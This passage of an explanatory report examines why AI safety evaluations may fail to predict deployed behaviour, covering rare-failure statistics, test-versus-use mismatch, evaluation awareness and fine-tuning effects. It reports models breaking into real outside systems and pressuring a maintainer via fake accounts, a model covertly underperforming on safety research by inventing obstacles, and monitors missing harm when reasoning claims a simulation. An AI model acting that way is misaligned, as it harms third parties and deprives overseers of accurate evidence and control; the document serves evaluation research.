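These calculations seem to conflict with Barnett and Thiergart's argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't put an upper limit on a model's capabilities. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then built a new scaffold, with which the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

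More trials would not have prevented this error. After 100,000 attempts under the original scaffold, testers would have known the 5% figure precisely but still not known that 71% was possible. The rule of three bounds the rate of an event under a fixed procedure, but a capability is what the model can do under the best procedure anyone finds. Kaur accepts this and says a clean benchmark result is almost no evidence that every attempt to elicit an output will fail.

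Kaur is optimistic about testing for common harms. If a company asks whether its assistant gives harmful replies to more than 1 in 100 ordinary requests, a few hundred well-chosen trials can answer the question, because no attacker is searching for a better scaffold and customers use the same procedure as the test. Barnett and Thiergart also accept statistical predictions about further tasks drawn from the same set, but they object to treating the test set as a stand-in for everything the model might do.

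The two views do differ on skilled red-teaming. Kaur's formula implies that failed attempts to elicit an ability can be strong evidence that the model lacks it, if q₁ is high. Barnett and Thiergart argue, in effect, that nobody can establish q₁ in general, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out all of a model's ability. A reference model helps when people already know what the dangerous ability looks like. Testers can train one to exploit known types of software flaw and check that their methods reveal that ability, but they can't train one to use a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

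This gap matters less for misuse by people than for a model that acts on its own, because with misuse testers only have to outdo the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short even for misuse.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. Civil aviation commonly requires critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of ten billion hours before it failed. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and they could rarely afford more than ten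 copies.

Fixing faults along the way does not shorten the required testing enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs in an earlier experiment and extrapolated the observed improvement to the required failure rate. Removing the last fault alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They showed that if someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches the program run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion. By the same reasoning, after 520 clean replies, the insurer has an even chance that the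 next 520 will be clean, and about 1 chance in 1,900 that the next million will be.

Stronger conclusions need a stronger starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. The test adds so little that they must essentially believe this before they start. Such a belief might come from the development method's track record. But if a method has produced n successful products and no failures, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give only 90%. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no way to measure that resemblance.

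An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it argued that its next model will be safe because its previous eight were. It would also have to show that those eight were as safe as it says, and it may not know this for rare failures.

AI testers do have the advantage of speed. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible when testers can run a system much faster than it receives inputs in use. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The insurer's assistant gets about 800 e-mails a day, and testers could run many copies of it at once.

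When trials are easy to run, other doubts matter more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their paper after some 20 years and observed that faster computers had made very long tests possible, so confidence now depended more on the test equipment and on the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether an output is correct. The insurer's oracle is the two people who read every reply. They could hardly read 100,000, so a larger test would probably use another AI model as judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one. If it always misses one kind of harm, running more trials won't reveal it.

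How low a failure probability people can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Littlewood and Strigini call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They also corrected a common misreading of their work, that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

The sample sizes in the table apply to testers who sample replies from the system itself and wait for a harmful one. Researchers have recently adapted methods from other fields that need fewer samples. In *importance sampling*, they sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for how much more likely it is to give each reply. Suppose a particular harmful reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the real model and a 1 in 10 chance of coming from the altered one. Each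 time it appears, they count it as one thousandth of a harmful reply. It appears about 50 times in 500 samples, which adds up to 0.05 harmful replies, a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adjusting the network's internal activity to weaken its refusals. For harm rates of around 1 in 10,000, they got usable estimates from 500 samples. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing requires. The method requires access to the weights, so an insurer that rents its model can't use it. It also relies on an AI judge to detect harm.

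Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the weights of the altered model instead, so they didn't need examples of the rare behaviour to start from. They estimated probabilities down to one in a billion. For the rarest events in the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. But the models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were just the appearance of particular pieces of text. On the smaller model, estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million could be wrong by a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a system meets a precise limit.

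*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of replies that run on far too long, for models whose weights are secret. The method works in stages. It sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the longest replies, and searches among similar prompts for replies at least as long. If each stage keeps the top tenth, prompts that survive three stages represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original population. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It depends on a graded measure, such as length, that shows when a reply is getting closer to the bad outcome. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

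Forecasting instead extrapolates from the requests that come closest to causing harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when every sampled reply is harmless, some requests have a higher probability than others. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of requests.

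One test used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, mostly by measuring the probability of a specific harmful text. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they would lead a developer to release a system it should have held back.

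The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, since checking them against billions of requests would have cost too much. They also depend on test and deployment requests coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will often be a good guide to future use, but they point out that attackers can adapt their requests to the model and that people may start using it in new settings.

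## Checking that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use

The insurer's upper bound of 0.57% applies to e-mails like the 520 prompts, which testers wrote to provoke harmful replies. Customers send a different mix of e-mails, and further calculation can't extend the bound to them. Whether a test result also holds in use is a question of *external validity*. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, define this as whether the support that evidence gives extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which an institution will use a system. A pass can lack external validity because the test doesn't resemble use, because the developer trained or selected the model to pass, or because the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

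### Resemblance between test and use

Suppose the assistant replies harmfully to every e-mail that contains a policy number and harmlessly to all others. Only 1 in 10,000 prompts like the testers' contains a policy number, but 95% of customers' e-mails do. The assistant then has about a 95% chance of passing the test (0.9999^520), and it will reply harmfully to 95% of customers' e-mails. Kaur gives the general form of this counterexample. Let Q be the mix of inputs in the test, P the mix in use, and h(x) equal 1 if input x gets a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A clean result limits the average of h over Q but not over P, because harmful inputs may be very rare in Q and very common in P.

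To get from Q to P, the insurer needs a *linking assumption*. A simple one is that no kind of e-mail is more than k times as common among customers as in the test:

if P(x) ≤ k × Q(x) for every x, then (harm rate in use) ≤ k × (harm rate in the test)

If k is 10, the insurer's bound becomes 5.7%. In the policy-number example k is 9,500, so the bound is useless. If customers send a kind of e-mail that the testers would never have written, no value of k gives a valid bound. The insurer must then assume that the assistant treats those e-mails like the ones in the test, and needs evidence for that assumption.

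Kaur measured how closely two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared words and another used a neural network to compare meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. By a different measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model that passes both may still not have been tested on a representative sample of real use.

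These figures show that the linking assumption needs support, but not that it is false. A model might refuse harmful requests equally often in both sets despite the different wording. The comparison also covers only ordinary traffic, while real use includes deliberate attacks. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that researchers could use to check this at scale, and would rather see them build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

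Even a realistic test can score the wrong thing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the final score did not show how the agent had behaved. In one, customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. In another, project maintainers would have rejected half of the software fixes that passed a popular benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read both the score and the *logs*, which record what an agent was told, did and produced.

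### Tests built from real traffic

Evaluators can make a test resemble use by taking its inputs from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details, cut each one off just after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

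They compared this method with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had already led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap between the methods is large. The comparison also shows that taking prompts from real use isn't enough if testers keep only the difficult ones.

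The method predicted exact rates less well. Its forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates. Those forecasts beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but over all 20 categories they were not clearly better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The method did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot.

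The largest error was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that only the software around the model could differ from real use. Differences in that software were the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An insurer that replays last year's e-mails could make the same mistake by testing its assistant without the live customer database.

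Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change live systems, so running an unreleased model on those systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses for coding agents inside OpenAI. They then asked an AI judge to pick the real transcript from pairs containing one real and one simulated. At first the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

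Outsiders can't see a developer's traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 64% of the time, forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. A likely weakness, OpenAI notes, is that people who volunteered to share their chats may have left out sensitive uses.

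The study's figures do not cover a product like the insurer's, because the main sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic through the programming interface. The insurer can still use the method by replaying its own e-mail archive. This would test the assistant on real questions about burst pipes, but it would show little about how the assistant uses a browser, because old e-mails contain no web pages for it to open. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, and that a replay will usually miss very rare failures.

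### Training and selecting against the test

A developer can run the same tests on many versions of a model, adjusting the training after each failure until a version passes, and then release that one. Since the developer would keep going until a version passed, outsiders learn less from the pass than they would if the developer had tested only one version.

Suppose a training method is either sound or gives every version the same hidden fault, and both are equally likely. With the pass rates used earlier (0.95 for a sound version, 0.10 for a faulty one), a pass by a single version raises the probability that the method is sound to 0.90. Now suppose the developer tests up to 20 versions and releases the first that passes. If the results are independent, a faulty method will lead to a release 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), and a sound method almost always will. An outsider who learns only that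 the released version passed should put the probability that the method is sound at 0.53.

Reporting the failures would restore most of the lost information. If the developer reports that the first version passed, the figure returns to 0.90. If ten versions failed before one passed, the method is almost certainly faulty. Selection weakens the evidence less when some versions are sound and others faulty, because the version that passes then tends to be a sound one. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and what it changed after each failure.

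Training on the test can undermine it more than selection can, because it can make a faulty model as likely to pass as a sound one. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular formulations from avoiding the harm itself. A model may learn to refuse requests phrased like those in the test but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistently a model responds to rewordings, and how much better it resists known kinds of attack than new ones.

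In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Other training carried over to quite different situations. For example, teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Someone who saw only the test scores might have thought the first kind of training worked, though it did little outside the test.

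Anthropic has not found a general way to make such training carry over. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The usual remedy is to hold some tests back. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, so that developers can't train on them. But even a held-back test loses value with use, because a developer who reworks a failing model until it passes is using the test to guide training.

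### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass because it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says their team first saw this recognition arise unprompted in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in about 1–2% of cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute later reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The tests differed, so these figures don't measure a trend precisely, but testers can no longer assume that recognition is rare.

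For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to separate recognition of a test from the effects of that recognition. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript from the company's audits, and an AI judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

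That omission affects how much credit Mythos 5.2 should get for its good results. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software), the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be more careful, or it may be better at noticing tests. Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

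Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests based on behaviour. Realistic inputs can make it much rarer. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about the oversight process:

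| Source of transcripts | Judged to be an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and many of its mistakes about real use involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replaying stored conversations therefore removes many clues that testers add unintentionally. It can't cover situations missing from those conversations, including most of the severe harms that alignment tests are meant to detect.

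The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that models' ability to recognise tests is less dangerous than it seems if they spot tests most of the time but not always. A model that recognises 99% of 1,000 test scenarios still mistakes about ten for real use. If it misbehaves in half of the cases it believes are real, it will almost certainly do so at least once in those ten. But it would fail only about five of the 1,000 scenarios, and a 0.5% failure rate looks excellent in a summary table. Testers who rely on this argument therefore have to investigate every failure and not just report the average. The argument fails for a more cautious model that misbehaves only when it is sure the situation is real.

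### Simulations that turned out to be real

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products.

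The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model examined the internet connection at length, concluded that it was seeing a replica of the whole internet, and stopped once it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

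In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It later withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. When it reran Mythos 5 from chosen points with edited evidence, making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task.

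UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, in a test where it had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

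UK AISI then replayed this run in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary that the model was working from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. It went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

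The researchers also questioned the model directly. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Its answers improved as the evidence grew, but its conduct did not. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. An evaluator who relied on questions alone would have passed models that carried out these attacks.

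### What the incidents show about tests

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has correctly identified the test as a simulation. The incidents make that identification a much weaker reason to discount the behaviour, since models also described their environment as simulated while attacking real systems.

The incidents also show how a set of tests can miss a serious fault. Anthropic's audits before release had found milder misbehaviour but had not indicated that it could be this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of reality and simulation. Passing the earlier audits was evidence about the situations they covered, which did not include this one.

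The incidents don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because they happened in exercises that called for an attack, with safeguards off. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and production safeguards would add protection. But in Anthropic's later tests, Mythos 5 also tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox during ordinary programming tasks.

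Those later tests, together with a set of 100 simulated security scenarios from UK AISI, give very different rates for the same models:

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: severe harm in a security exercise with no permitted solution | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Anthropic: attempts to leave the sandbox in programming tasks | 59% | 15% | 0% |
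| Anthropic: attack on an outside company in a simplified copy of another incident | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UK AISI: attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside party | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 does worst in every test that separates the models, so their order is roughly consistent across tests. But the rates of misbehaviour vary so much that someone predicting how often Mythos 5.1 would misbehave in a new setting could pick any figure from 0% to 30%.

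Two of OpenAI's models even ranked in opposite order on two tests. In OpenAI's test, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond the authorised target and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 32% of samples and Sol in 7%. The two tests counted different actions, and Astra stated in 89% of UK AISI's samples that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Still, Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test did not predict its behaviour in a similar test, which is a reason to doubt that the result predicts behaviour in use.

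Two models can also pass for different reasons. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in any of UK AISI's samples. Opus 5.5's stated reason for not attacking was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack in a setting with fewer obstacles. The researchers base this comparison on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause, but an evaluator who read only the scores would have no warning of this risk.

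Good results are also harder to interpret when models recognise the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of samples, and the newer Claude models did so much more often, so UK AISI can't say how much of their improvement comes from better alignment. One Anthropic result avoids part of this problem. Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and found much less of it in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5. It had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained those models, so it could hardly have trained them to pass this test. Anthropic now uses similar scenarios before release, and future models' results on them will be weaker evidence if it also uses them to guide training.

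### Underperformance that a model does not disclose

A model can also hold back ability without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research. OpenAI staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when the work was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two descriptions.

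The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI could not find the exact cause, though the gap grew during reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks). Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

In a capability evaluation, a low score is a pass, so a model that hides its ability can pass without being safe. OpenAI's finding on research tasks shows that the description of a task can change how much ability a model displays, and that the change may go unnoticed. It doesn't show that Astra holds back in tests of dangerous skills. Testers can look for this effect of the description by giving the model the same task under different descriptions and comparing the scores, as OpenAI did.

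### Looking inside the model and at the record

Realistic tests make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but they don't rule it out. Some evaluators therefore also examine the model's internal activity, which may represent a test even when the model writes nothing about one. So far this evidence is weak. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's analysis weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. For Mythos 5.2, the method can flag transcripts in which recognising a test seems to have shaped a choice, but it doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. To find that out, evaluators have to compare the model's behaviour in similar situations where it does and doesn't recognise a test.

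The most direct check is to compare the test with records of actual use. Williams and colleagues do this by fixing their forecast before release and repeating the measurement afterwards. The comparison works only if the developer looks at the right records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was discovered in August, while staff were assembling further transcripts for METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

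The tool that reads the records also has to detect harm. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. In other cases, reading the reasoning helps. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's incident, and would probably have missed it if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

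The insurer could run its own comparison at modest cost. Before release, it would run the system on a random sample of past e-mails, have people grade the replies, and predict how many replies per thousand will be harmful or wrong in use. After a month, it would grade a random sample of real replies by the same rules. If it had predicted 2 bad replies per thousand and found 40, it should stop citing the test as evidence of how the system behaves with customers until it has found the cause. This check suits mistakes the insurer can correct by letter, such as wrong advice about cover, but it comes too late for a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon.

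## When the model itself is changed after the evaluation

The insurer can compare its forecast with a month of real replies only if the assistant's weights stay the same for that month. If someone trains the model further, the old result is evidence about the new model only if we assume that a system safe before the change is still safe after it.

More testing of the old model can't establish this premise. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's inputs and outputs, however long, can certify how the model will behave after one more step of training. Two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still react differently to the same training, because different weights can produce the same answers. The researchers built models to pass standard safety tests and then fail them badly after one small update on harmless data. Ordinary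 versions of the same models changed little after such an update, and the paper doesn't claim that this fragility is common in normal training. To find out how often models still pass after a change, researchers have to change real models and test them again.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that customers can damage a model's safety without meaning to. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 requests of kinds that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Mixing several hundred examples of safe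 behaviour into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to between 20% and 22%, still about four times its original rate.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones lose safety in the same way, by amounts that vary widely. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring and repairing this damage, reports on 16 small models after one pass of harmless training. The table gives each model's original refusal rate, averaged over seven benchmarks of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after training on each subject:

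| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Five of the 16 lost less than six points, and the other 11 lost more than 15. If a loss of under six points counts as staying safe, then a, the chance that a safe system stays safe through the change, is about 0.3 for this group. It looks much higher for maths, where all four models stayed safe. But the training subject doesn't generally predict the loss well, since after training on code, one Llama model lost most of its refusals and Qwen lost almost none.

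Each of those figures comes from a single training run, and a second run could have given a different one. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced one version that complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another that complied with 82%. The researchers also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which did far less damage than training on answers written by people. That suggests the new content causes most of the harm, so an insurer that trains its assistant on company letters can't assume that a small, polite data set is safe.

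Some safety scores do hold after fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on five harmless data sets and sent them 1,840 unsafe prompts. When the models were trained on the four sets with checkable answers, harmful replies generally became more common in the first pass or two through the data and then rarer again. After five passes, the two largest models were roughly as safe as at the start, and only the smallest was worse on average. Qwen-3-4B, which was less safe to begin with, often improved. In the version that did best at maths, its share of harmful replies fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

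Part of the disagreement with *SafeTune* probably comes from when and how the researchers measured safety. *SafeTune* tested models after one training pass, about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the most harm (although Fraser and colleagues found no recovery over five passes). *SafeTune* also counted refusals, but a model can answer an unsafe request harmlessly without refusing. The choice of benchmark can also change the result. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

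Automatic judges also introduce errors. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models began to answer everything with a single letter, even requests for help with crimes. The judge marked many of these letters as unsafe. In the insurer's imagined case, the scoring fault had the opposite effect and counted 520 blank replies as harmless. Testers can catch both errors by checking that the model still writes sensible answers.

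A general safety score can also change little while the behaviour that matters for the system's use gets worse. In another *SafeTune* experiment, researchers trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. On hostile prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model already handled these prompts badly before the training, which the general score did not show.

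Language also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after harmless training in that language. Results in medicine are mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical training lowered the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three others were less safe.

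After a customer fine-tunes a model, the old pass is mainly a baseline. It supports the claim that the starting model behaved well, and without it nobody could tell how much the fine-tuning changed. The insurer should at least send the 520 prompts to the old and new models and score both sets of replies by the same rules. It also needs to test for unfair or wrong decisions about claims, in every language its customers use, and to check ordinary e-mails. It has to run all of these tests on the exact copy it will release, because another training run with a different seed produces a different model.

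### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on faulty data can change its behaviour on subjects the data never mention. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which they presented the same code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

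Changing a model after its evaluation can have a large effect on its behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

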